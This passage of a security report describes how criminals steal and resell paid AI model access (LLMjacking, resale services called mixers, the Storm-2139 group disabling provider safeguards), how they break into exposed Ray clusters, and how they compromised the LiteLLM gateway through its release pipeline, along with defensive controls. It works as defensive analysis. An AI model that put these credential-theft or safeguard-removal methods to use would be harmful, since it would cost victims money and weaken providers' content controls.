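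Hardware also has a shared dependence. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, so chip manufacturing is more concentrated than the number of brands suggests.

### Companies that own several layers

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concluded that Nvidia was paying for Hugging Face's strategic position in open-source AI more than for its current business. The sellers include AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, three Hugging Face investors that compete with Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

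The purchase would put the largest AI chipmaker in charge of a leading model hub, but it would not in itself give attackers a new way in. The danger would grow if Nvidia combined the two companies' login or software distribution systems, because one break-in could then reach the users of both. On the other hand, Nvidia can afford to spend far more on security than a company with $150 million in revenue. It has promised to keep the hub open to the whole industry, but that promise does not cover security.

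Google already owns more of the layers than Nvidia would. It designs chips, runs the third-largest cloud, sells access to its own models and operates a chatbot. Epoch AI found that Google also held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its own chips. A customer may use one Google account for both servers and models, and a thief who steals the password to an account with broad permissions could use both. Market shares for individual layers do not measure this risk.

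Companies that compete in one layer also depend on each other in the next. Anthropic rents Google's chips and uses Amazon's, and its own platform business now ranks among the ten largest cloud providers. An attack on one of these companies could disrupt its competitors' services.

### Evidence against consolidation

The market appears to be opening up, based on some of the newest figures. Nvidia is losing ground in chip numbers and future contracts. Amazon's cloud share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Synergy says neoclouds are taking market share from many established providers. SpaceX launched cloud services this year and went straight into the top ten.

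The market for models is even less settled. The lead in quality has passed repeatedly between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and customers can download an open-weight model instead. A criminal who spends months on an attack that exploits one model's quirks may find that its users have switched to another. Frequent changes of leader protect customers much less against attacks on a shared format, gateway or library, because they often keep those when they change models.

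The number of competitors may also fall. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle to make a profit over the coming years and predicts the market will consolidate.

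## Theft and resale of paid model access

In February 2024, X-Force considered the AI market too fragmented to interest many criminals. Three months later, the security company Sysdig reported a theft of model access and coined the term LLMjacking. By late 2026, a trade in stolen access had developed, and thieves had run up bills of as much as $1 million for some victims.

Resellers can profit from stolen API keys because a provider charges the company that owns a key for every token the model reads or writes, and it can't easily tell whether the company or a thief sent the request. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes a scheme in which subscribers pay a reseller and send questions to its server, which forwards them to the model with a stolen key and passes back the answers.

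### The first cases

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes a case in which intruders broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found credentials for a cloud account. They used these credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, which Amazon hosts for its cloud customers. They also had a script that could check whether a credential worked with any of ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

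The script drew little attention because it sent only requests that were bound to fail, not real prompts. The type of error showed whether the account could use a model. The intruders also checked whether the customer was recording prompts. Brucato found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from many users and forwards them with keys that the users never see. He took this as evidence that the intruders meant to sell access, though he did not observe a sale.

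News reports often repeat Sysdig's figure of $46,000 a day, but it was not anyone's bill. Brucato calculated what a thief could spend by using an account's entire quota for Claude 2 in four of Amazon's regions, which are separate groups of data centres:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Few resellers would have had enough customers in 2024 to sustain that level of use around the clock, but newer models cost more. Later that year Sysdig put the potential cost at over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, according to CyberInsider, and recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service on 11 July. By then thieves had also begun to activate models that the account's owner had never turned on.

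In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against unidentified members of one such group. Two months later it named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the network had collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including its own, and disabled some of the safeguards. The network then resold access along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The stolen accounts therefore gave its customers both a discount and a way to break the provider's content rules without using their own names.

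### From a stolen key to a paying customer

A thief first needs a working credential. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises what Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, Google's break-in investigation business, learned from cases in 2026. The intruders most often started with a stolen cloud credential, which may give access to much more than a model. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub.

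Infostealer malware is another source, and it now searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain API keys in readable text, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. A group that Google calls UNC6993 set up a fake portal for joining a community of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained a live access token, which let the group bypass both passwords and the second login check. Thieves can also take many keys at once from a gateway, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warned after the compromise of LiteLLM.

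Ordinary chatbot logins are plentiful but less useful to thieves than API keys. IBM counted 300,000 ChatGPT credentials on sale but noted that those it observed no longer worked. Even a working login usually gives the thief only one person's monthly subscription, with its usage limits, whereas a thief with an API key can run up charges until the key reaches a quota or somebody revokes it. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that nobody on criminal forums would pay much for a private AI account but that buyers would pay for a company's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

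The thief then tests the credential and, if necessary, gives it wider permissions. Business Standard describes a theft in May 2026 in which CrowdStrike, a security company, recorded both steps. The attacker had a long-term access key for a cloud account and first checked what it was allowed to do. The account could not yet use the AI models, so the attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the requirements for model access in the cloud's administrative console.

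Nearly 200,000 requests followed in an initial two-minute burst, or more than 1,600 a second, before an automatic limit slowed the traffic. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions. CrowdStrike concluded that many probably came from the attacker's customers. If so, the attacker already had customers when it added this account to its supply. The attacker also sent occasional small requests to check that the service was still available.

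We can't infer much about the cost from the number of requests, because CrowdStrike gave no final bill and the provider may have rejected many of them. We also can't measure how fast the trade has grown by comparing the burst directly with Sysdig's 85,000 requests in a day, because the two companies were watching different customers.

CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which the attacker inflates the victim's bill to cause financial harm. Cost harvesting was the most common damaging technique CrowdStrike observed against AI systems in the year to June 2026. But a reseller with heavy users can leave almost the same records as a saboteur, so investigators often have to guess the motive that separates the two.

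### What decoy servers record

Some thieves look for unprotected AI servers. Researchers can observe them with honeypots, decoy systems that record who attacks them and how. The security company Pillar recorded about 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) linked part of this activity to silver.inc, a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

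Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain in which a network of bots scans the internet for open AI servers, computers tied to silver.inc test the ones it finds, and the marketplace sells access. The tests came on average two to eight hours after public scanning. The researchers acknowledge that this delay could mean either that the operation runs its own scanners or that, instead of scanning, it uses results published by legitimate search engines for internet-connected devices.

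A longer version of the report by Cohen and Fogel says that the 35,000 sessions took place over 40 days, at an average of 972 a day. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 40 days at that rate would produce 38,880 sessions, and 35,000 sessions would take only 36 days. Neither version explains the difference, which is too small to affect the argument.

SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* links all 35,000 sessions to the silver.inc operation, but the longer version attributes them to multiple threat actors, including those behind a separate campaign that probed servers running MCP connectors. By late January, such probes made up 60% of the attack traffic. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between the two campaigns and thought the attackers behind the second were preparing to move deeper into companies' networks. They did not say how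 many of the 35,000 sessions came from silver.inc.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, counted about 91,000 attack sessions on its AI decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced roughly 80,000 of them in eleven days, so most of the traffic could have come from one person running a program. GreyNoise thought whoever controlled the addresses was looking for misconfigured proxies that would give access to paid models.

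Visits to a honeypot are good evidence that somebody is looking for exposed services, because legitimate customers have no reason to use it. A honeypot can also record which tools visitors use and how soon they arrive. But these visits don't reach a real victim, so they can't be used to count how many companies lost money. The totals also depend on how many decoys a researcher runs and where, and some visitors may be other researchers. Adding Pillar's sessions to GreyNoise's would be a mistake, since the same scanners may have visited both.

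Pillar's decoys also do not show where silver.inc obtained everything it sold. Many open servers run Ollama, a free program for open-weight models, and breaking into one gives a thief computing time but usually no access to Claude or ChatGPT. To sell that access, a reseller needs keys, accounts or an open gateway that holds them.

### The resale market in 2026

Mandiant responded to several LLMjacking cases in 2026, at finance, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) reported that attacks had cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges. According to Infosecurity Magazine, charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some companies they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thieves' access. Sysdig had estimated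 that charges could reach $100,000 a day, and Mandiant saw charges of that size on its clients' accounts. Google did not say how much the clients eventually had to pay.

According to Google, these sums could reach six digits "in a matter of hours", not in six minutes as TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported.

Google also saw criminals specialising. Some break into companies, and others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen credentials, measure how much each customer uses and hide where the requests come from. In one investigation, two separate groups worked together to compromise a company's AI accounts and make money from them. This makes it easier to get started, because no group needs to know both how to break into cloud accounts and how to find subscribers.

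Google traced stolen keys to one mixer, Jet Night, which sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. A thief who supplied the service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Google believes Jet Night could profit at $60 a month only by using stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because Google had reported in May that some threat actors got cheap access by abusing free trials and pooling accounts.

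If all those charges had come from the 500,000 calls, each call would have cost almost $2, which is possible for very long requests to an expensive model. But Google described its worst single days as "exceeding $100,000", an odd way to report nearly $1 million in eight hours, so the charges probably built up over a longer period.

Jet Night used Telegram to announce several outages, which Google attributes to victims who found the break-ins and revoked their keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, says that some other sellers offer to replace an account for free if the provider blocks it. It also mentions discounts of up to 97% on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

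The number of buyers and sellers on the forums Google watches rose sharply in 2026, and ITmedia reports that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled. Because prices rose even as more sellers arrived, demand must have grown faster than supply, unless the accounts on offer had improved. Buyers mostly wanted commercial models such as Claude and Gemini, and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin.

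Some intruders keep the stolen computing power for themselves. In April an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to rent powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. The attacker also applied for a larger quota and ran an AI system over the victim's data. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, installed open-weight models in other organisations' cloud accounts. Running its own models there could keep the group's prompts away from providers that monitor for misuse, so it had a reason to steal computing time even if it could afford to pay.

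### A better business than crypto-mining?

Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, and Collier called LLMjacking the new crypto-mining. Both crimes can begin with the same stolen cloud credential, and both make money from computing that someone else pays for. A thief who already mines cryptocurrency on hijacked accounts could therefore switch easily, especially if a mixer will buy the access.

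The main difference between reselling stolen model access and mining cryptocurrency on a hijacked account is speed. Mining consumes computing power gradually, and the thief can continue until the owner notices. A company that suddenly spends $100,000 in a day will probably notice sooner. If a hijacked account earned $100 a day from mining and the owner took a month to discover it, the thief would make $3,000. If the same account supplied $10,000 worth of model use in one day and a reseller sold it at half price, the criminals would take in $5,000 even if the owner shut them out that evening.

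The victims' losses are a poor guide to what the criminals earn, which depends heavily on the discount they offer. At 40–60% off, $100,000 of stolen usage would bring in $40,000 to $60,000, but at 97% off it would bring in only $3,000. The gap is even harder to estimate for Jet Night, which charges a flat fee and would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to take in $1 million.

A miner can sell coins on an open market without finding customers, whereas a mixer must advertise, handle complaints and keep replacing keys. If model prices fell sharply or coin prices soared, some thieves would go back to mining. Google has not published counts of the two crimes that would show whether the switch has begun, and CrowdStrike still lists mining alongside LLM abuse among the reasons criminals target the cloud. Collier says Google saw only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026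 and an emerging ecosystem by November.

IBM's forecast fits poorly with LLMjacking, which Sysdig reported only three months later. The thieves did not need a dominant model. Their script covered ten services, and silver.inc later advertised access to more than 30 providers, so a provider's low market share gave its customers little protection.

Wider adoption of AI explains the growth of this trade without any 50% threshold, since more companies now have accounts worth stealing and more people want access to the best models. IBM could still point out that the trade remained small in 2024 and grew as companies adopted AI, roughly as it had predicted, and that most buyers want a handful of famous models.

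### Limiting the loss

Brucato's formula also shows how a company can limit its losses. The maximum charge depends on the quota, the model's price, the number of regions and how long the theft lasts. In his example, blocking three regions that the company doesn't use would reduce the maximum from $46,080 to $11,520 a day. Cutting the quota in the remaining region to 50,000 tokens a minute would reduce the maximum to $1,152 a day. If the company also revoked the key within an hour, the thief could spend no more than $48.

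A quota protects the company only if an attacker cannot change it. The attacker who rented graphics processors in April requested more of them through the cloud's quota system. Another, according to TechRadar, repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Only a few administrators should therefore be able to raise quotas, and no program should use their credentials.

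Controls on who can switch on AI services are at least as useful, because a company that doesn't use AI can still be billed for it. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using AI services. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security event. Brucato recommends central policies that restrict what each account can do. He warns against relying on the form that cloud providers require before they enable some models, since it only slows an attacker down.

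| Control | How it limits the loss | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logins on every AI server | Keeps out thieves who scan for open servers | A thief with a valid key |
| Temporary credentials instead of permanent keys | An old leaked key no longer works | Live tokens, like those UNC6993 stole |
| Minimal permissions for each account | A thief cannot activate models or create new keys | A flaw that lets the thief become an administrator |
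| Quotas and rate limits | Cap the charges per minute or day | Thieves who can raise the cap or add accounts |
| Alerts on new services, models and regions | Shorten the theft | Small thefts that resemble normal use |

Alerts based only on spending arrive late, and the monthly invoice arrives even later. One group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to trigger a spending alert, so the first warning would have come after the resale had begun. A sudden change in which models or regions an account uses can reveal the theft sooner, but this helps only if somebody is watching at night and has the authority to cut off access.

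Revoking the first key may not end the theft. Some of the intruders in Mandiant's cases had created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. Others searched code and databases for more credentials. A company that finds an unexplained AI charge therefore has to check the rest of its cloud account for signs of data theft and new logins, even if the thief seems to have wanted only free use of a model.

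## Break-ins to AI servers: the Ray clusters

A large AI model often needs more computing power than one machine has. Ray is free software for running programs on a cluster, a group of machines that work together. A developer submits a program, called a job, and Ray divides the work among the machines. Companies use Ray to train and fine-tune models and to answer users' requests. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the software's users.

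For years, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's control panel over the network could submit a job without a password. Ray's developers assumed that each company would keep its cluster on a network only trusted colleagues could reach, but many left theirs open to the internet. The earliest known intruders were running their own programs on these exposed clusters by September 2023, five months before X-Force predicted that criminals would eventually find AI worth attacking.

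### The first campaign

Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported the attacks in March 2024 and named the weakness ShadowRay. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In its 2025 index, IBM mentioned a campaign against an open-source AI framework and named the same three sectors, so it almost certainly meant this one.

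The oldest trace Oligo found was a remote-control connection that an intruder opened on 5 September 2023. Researchers did not publish the weakness until 28 November, so at least one attacker had found it independently. The first mining program Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024, and there is little evidence of what the intruders did in the months between.

Estimates of the number of victims differ. Oligo wrote that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, but also that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Both can be true because a cluster contains many machines. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported only 315 hosts with an exposed Ray control panel on 28 March 2024. Censys scans the whole internet, but it detects only the panels, not the machines behind them. If each panel controlled ten machines, 315 panels would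 give access to more than 3,000.

The theft of computing time is the best documented part of the campaign. Most of the clusters Oligo identified contained either mining programs or remote-control connections. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 members in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have compromised at almost $1 billion. This estimate appears to be based on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive machine. At that price, $1 billion would rent fewer than 1,200 machines for a year. The estimate does not measure what the victims lost or what the attackers earned.

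Job records also showed that intruders had copied scrambled passwords from some machines. They had access to many other credentials, including keys for company databases, cloud accounts, Slack, the payment service Stripe, OpenAI and Hugging Face. A thief could have resold the OpenAI access or used a Hugging Face key to replace a company's published model with a tampered one, but Oligo did not report that anyone had done either. It also warned that attackers could steal models or interfere with their training, but described no cases of this.

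### A flaw or the user's mistake?

In late 2023 three groups of researchers reported five weaknesses in Ray, and Anyscale soon fixed all but the missing password check. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that this was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug" (CVEs are publicly listed security flaws), because Ray exists to run whatever code people send it, and anyone who can reach a cluster is already supposed to be able to run code there. Anyscale also feared that users would rely too much on a password and neglect the security of the network around the cluster. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication, a check on who is sending a request, in a future version.

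The researchers were more worried about how easily an outsider could get in. Garcia, who worked on the findings at the security firm Bishop Fox, said an attacker needed only access to the open ports and basic knowledge of the Python programming language, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Oligo found that many ready-made set-up files set the control panel to accept connections from any network, and that an official deployment guide encouraged this. Industry experts Oligo spoke to did not know the panel could run jobs.

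The dispute also put users at risk. Because the public list marked the entry as disputed, many scanning tools ignored it, so a company could check its software for known flaws and miss this one.

Anyscale had a point, since a company that puts a cluster on the open internet is ignoring a written warning. But a warning protects few people if they can go against it by following the product's installation instructions. In response to Oligo's findings, Anyscale called the affected clusters "misconfigured" and released a tool that checks for open ports. It added that the clusters it hosted for paying customers were safe because they had authentication enabled. Anyscale evidently considered authentication worth having on its own servers, although the two situations differ somewhat because customers need to reach a hosted service from outside.

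Anyscale took two years to add built-in authentication to Ray. Saglam (2025) announced it in November 2025 in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, and version 2.52.0 followed within days. Administrators could now require every request to carry a token, a long secret string that all the machines in a cluster share, but the feature was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated this default as a flaw in its own right and rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351*, the body responsible for the CVE entry withdrew it in December, saying it didn't identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model.

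Anyscale has since done most of what its critics wanted. According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Companies that never upgrade won't get either change. The original vulnerability entry was still marked as disputed in October 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). Ray's developers still tell users that a token is no substitute for a controlled network.

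Attackers have also found a way to reach Ray on a network that looks closed. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that they were exploiting another flaw, which Saglam (2026) explained in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. When a developer who runs Ray on a laptop visits a malicious web page, the page makes the browser send commands to Ray. This works even if the developer has exposed nothing to the internet, because the browser is inside the trusted network and loads pages from outside it. Ray version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. Requiring an authentication token would also block the attack, because the page cannot read the token. This is a stronger argument for authentication than the open clusters were, since a firewall would not have stopped the attack.

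### The second campaign

Oligo reported a larger campaign in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed it to a new group that called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. The attackers got in through the same missing password check, but their software was much better at spreading because each captured cluster searched the internet for others and sent them a harmless test command. Any server that ran the command reported back, so the attackers targeted only servers they knew they could control.

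Once inside, the attackers used Ray's scheduling system to start their program on every machine in the cluster. Captured machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but five days later they were using its competitor GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened another account within two hours.

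They also tried to avoid detection. Some of their programs used only about 60% of a cluster's processors, had names that resembled parts of the operating system, and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's control panel. Other programs shut down rival miners and blocked their connections. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a language model had written parts of the code, because it contained unnecessary explanations. One comment seemed to repeat a user's request. Their conclusion is plausible, though people write odd comments too. If they are right, the attackers also used AI to carry out the campaign.

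Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that the number of exposed servers had risen from a few thousand to more than 230,000, but this is a poor measure of how far the campaign grew. Some of the 230,000 were honeypots, and the researchers didn't say how many real servers attackers had compromised. Elsewhere they described the growth as tenfold, which would mean that about 20,000 servers had been exposed before, not a few thousand. The best evidence of scale comes from individual victims, one of which had a cluster of more than 1,000 machines.

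### AI or just processors?

In both campaigns the attackers mainly used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. The second group checked how many processors a machine had before installing its software, and at one point it raised the minimum from four to eight. It looked for Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor that cost $3–4 an hour to rent. It often shut down the victim's work to make room for mining, which would make little sense for an attacker who wanted to use the victim's model or watch what it was doing.

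Attackers did not need graphics processors to mine. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimated that the cluster of more than 1,000 machines, which attackers used for mining, would cost over $3 million a year to rent, or around $3,000 per machine. At the hourly price they gave, a single A100 would cost at least $26,000 a year, so most of the machines in that cluster must have had only ordinary processors.

Some evidence suggests a broader interest. The second group stole the credentials for a company's production database, and one captured server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. But database credentials are useful to almost any intruder, and Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote only that attackers could have taken the models. A thief who copied a model and left would be harder to detect than a miner who ran the processors for weeks, so Oligo could have missed some such thefts.

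AI still helped create the opportunity, because companies were buying large amounts of computing power and the teams that ran it knew more about models than about security. The attacks count as attacks on AI under the broad reading, because the intruders took over AI infrastructure, but they would probably have been just as willing to take over clusters used for other work.

The toolkits that X-Force expected partly existed by 2025. The second group used ordinary mining programs, but its method of moving through a cluster worked only on Ray. Nobody in these accounts measured Ray's market share, and the attackers did not need to know it because they found open clusters by scanning. They broke in with demonstration code that others had published, which saved them work.

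### Confirmed attacks on other AI software

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has evidence attackers are using. The catalogue includes the browser flaw in Ray and at least three flaws in Langflow, a free program for building AI agents by dragging components around a screen.

CISA added the first Langflow flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025 and gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it, according to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers* (2025) explained that versions before 1.3.0 ran code from any visitor without requiring a login. it-daily's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Langflow and Trend Micro* reported a second flaw, which agencies had to patch by 4 June 2026.

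The third vulnerability entered the catalogue around the beginning of August 2026. An attacker could combine several of Langflow's functions to run code, again without logging in, according to *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. ThaiCERT lists the product as IBM Langflow, so IBM, which made the forecast, now has its own AI software among the confirmed targets.

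An entry in CISA's catalogue is good evidence that a flaw has been exploited, but CISA does not publish the number of victims or the attackers' aims. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, CISA lists the first Langflow flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown, and The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports the same for the 2026 Ray flaw. An agent-building tool normally needs keys for the models and services it calls, so attackers could steal keys from a captured Langflow server and sell the access. They could also use the server to mine cryptocurrency.

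### Flaws in Nvidia's shared software

Security researchers have also found serious flaws in software that Nvidia supplies with its chips, but no victims are publicly known. One example is the Container Toolkit. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, each in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. The toolkit lets containers use the machine's graphics processors. To do this, part of it has to run outside the containers with extensive control over the machine.

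In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in the toolkit that let a specially prepared container break out and take over the whole machine. An attacker could rent space on a shared machine and then read or change other customers' data and models. If the cloud company had installed the same version throughout its data centres, the attacker could repeat the attack on one machine after another. Each break-out would expose only the customers on that machine, unless the attacker also found credentials for the systems that manage the other machines.

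Attackers have reason to prefer an open Ray cluster. Finding one takes almost no money or effort, whereas an attack through the toolkit may require an account with a cloud company, payment for a graphics processor and some luck in who else is using the machine. A cloud company can also fix the toolkit centrally, but nobody can do that for the Ray clusters that companies run themselves. No victims of attacks through the toolkit are known, but there may have been some, because an intruder who broke out of a container and only read files might leave few traces.

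In the known attacks, criminals targeted Ray before Nvidia's software, even though Nvidia supplies more than half of the world's AI computing power. This suggests that market share does not determine what criminals attack.

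## The two compromises of the LiteLLM gateway in 2026

In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM through official channels. LiteLLM is a popular free gateway that lets programs send requests to more than 100 models in OpenAI's format, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*. Gateways attract thieves because of the keys they hold, whereas the people who took over Ray clusters mostly wanted the processors.

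Developers use LiteLLM either as a library or as a gateway. The library runs inside a program and uses whatever keys that program has. The gateway runs on its own server and can store the keys for every provider in a database. The gateway may also have a login for the cloud account that hosts some of the models, so an intruder who takes over the gateway may get into that account too.

A gateway keeps in one place the keys that would otherwise be spread over dozens of programs and laptops, where somebody would eventually leak one. A company with a gateway has fewer places to protect but loses more if an attacker gets into the gateway. Many companies accept this tradeoff. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports 92 million LiteLLM downloads a month and names Nvidia, Netflix, AT&T and Okta among the users.

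### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free Aqua Security program that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of the project's automated accounts to release a malicious version, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, so developers who asked for an older version could also get the malicious code.

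LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explained in *Security Townhall Updates* that one bad component was enough because the pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to fetch and ran the scanner in the same environment as the steps that published releases, where permanent publishing credentials were also stored. According to an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), the malicious scanner read the pipeline's memory and took the token for publishing on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. LiteLLM described this route as its current understanding, not as proven.

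On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it there would not have revealed the attack. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the gateway component. Willison (2026) warned in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run it.

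The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and the settings where programs often keep their API keys. It then encrypted everything and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

Researchers at the company FutureSearch found the malware after a programming mistake made it start copies of itself until it crashed one of the company's computers, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. When the researchers reported the malware on GitHub, the attackers flooded the discussion with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

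LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours, which is consistent with Integrity360's quarantine time of 13:38 UTC. If LiteLLM is right, PyPI had blocked the package by about 11:20, half an hour before the time Integrity360 gives for FutureSearch's discovery. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, a period that covers both estimates.

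Most companies that ran LiteLLM as a gateway probably avoided the malware, because LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, did not use the malicious packages. The people at risk had installed the Python package themselves or another AI tool that automatically fetched the newest version of LiteLLM. The malware therefore ran mostly on developers' computers and in build pipelines, which hold valuable credentials but usually not the model keys for a whole company.

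### Counting the victims

The security company CloudSEK found that the March attack had exposed data from more than 2,500 organisations, including Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco. It called this the biggest supply-chain attack ever but stressed that exposure did not prove that attackers had compromised these organisations, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*.

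ITPro also reported that 434,000 build pipelines were potentially exposed, but SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as files from build pipelines, which seems more likely. Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 94,000 in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, including downloads of older, harmless versions. So 434,000 separate pipelines could hardly have fetched a malicious version from PyPI in the time available, but far fewer pipelines could have produced that many files.

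In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Samsung and Cisco appear in this analysis too, and the total is so close to CloudSEK's that Hudson Rock and CloudSEK probably worked from much the same data. We shouldn't add the two counts or treat them as independent confirmation of each other.

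The archive is better evidence than a download count because it shows that the attackers took data from the machines the files came from, but it does not establish that those machines belonged to 2,488 companies. A consultant's laptop might hold passwords for ten clients, for example, so all ten domains could appear in the archive even if the malware never ran on the clients' machines.

The archive also does not show how many of the stolen credentials the attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks TeamPCP as UNC6780, found attempts to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks for purposes such as ransomware and extortion, but it did not say how many succeeded. More attempts may have followed, since deleting the malicious package does not revoke keys that someone has already copied.

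### The attack of 21 October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It released new versions through a private repository and signed its Docker images so users could check where they came from. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The next attacker got in with a key that the company had leaked in May and forgotten to revoke.

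Jensen and Wang (2026) set out the company's findings in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May a settings file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal systems appeared in a public GitHub repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key, which still worked four and a half months later.

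The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. The platform needed a GitHub token to do this, and LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted one belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. The attacker took this token on 10 October. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed the second login check, so it did not ask for that check again, even before sensitive changes.

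The attacker had full control of LiteLLM's repositories for the next eleven days, and used it to collect the tokens of two more engineers and search the company's other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a fake repository, whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by one hyphen. When this change was not approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

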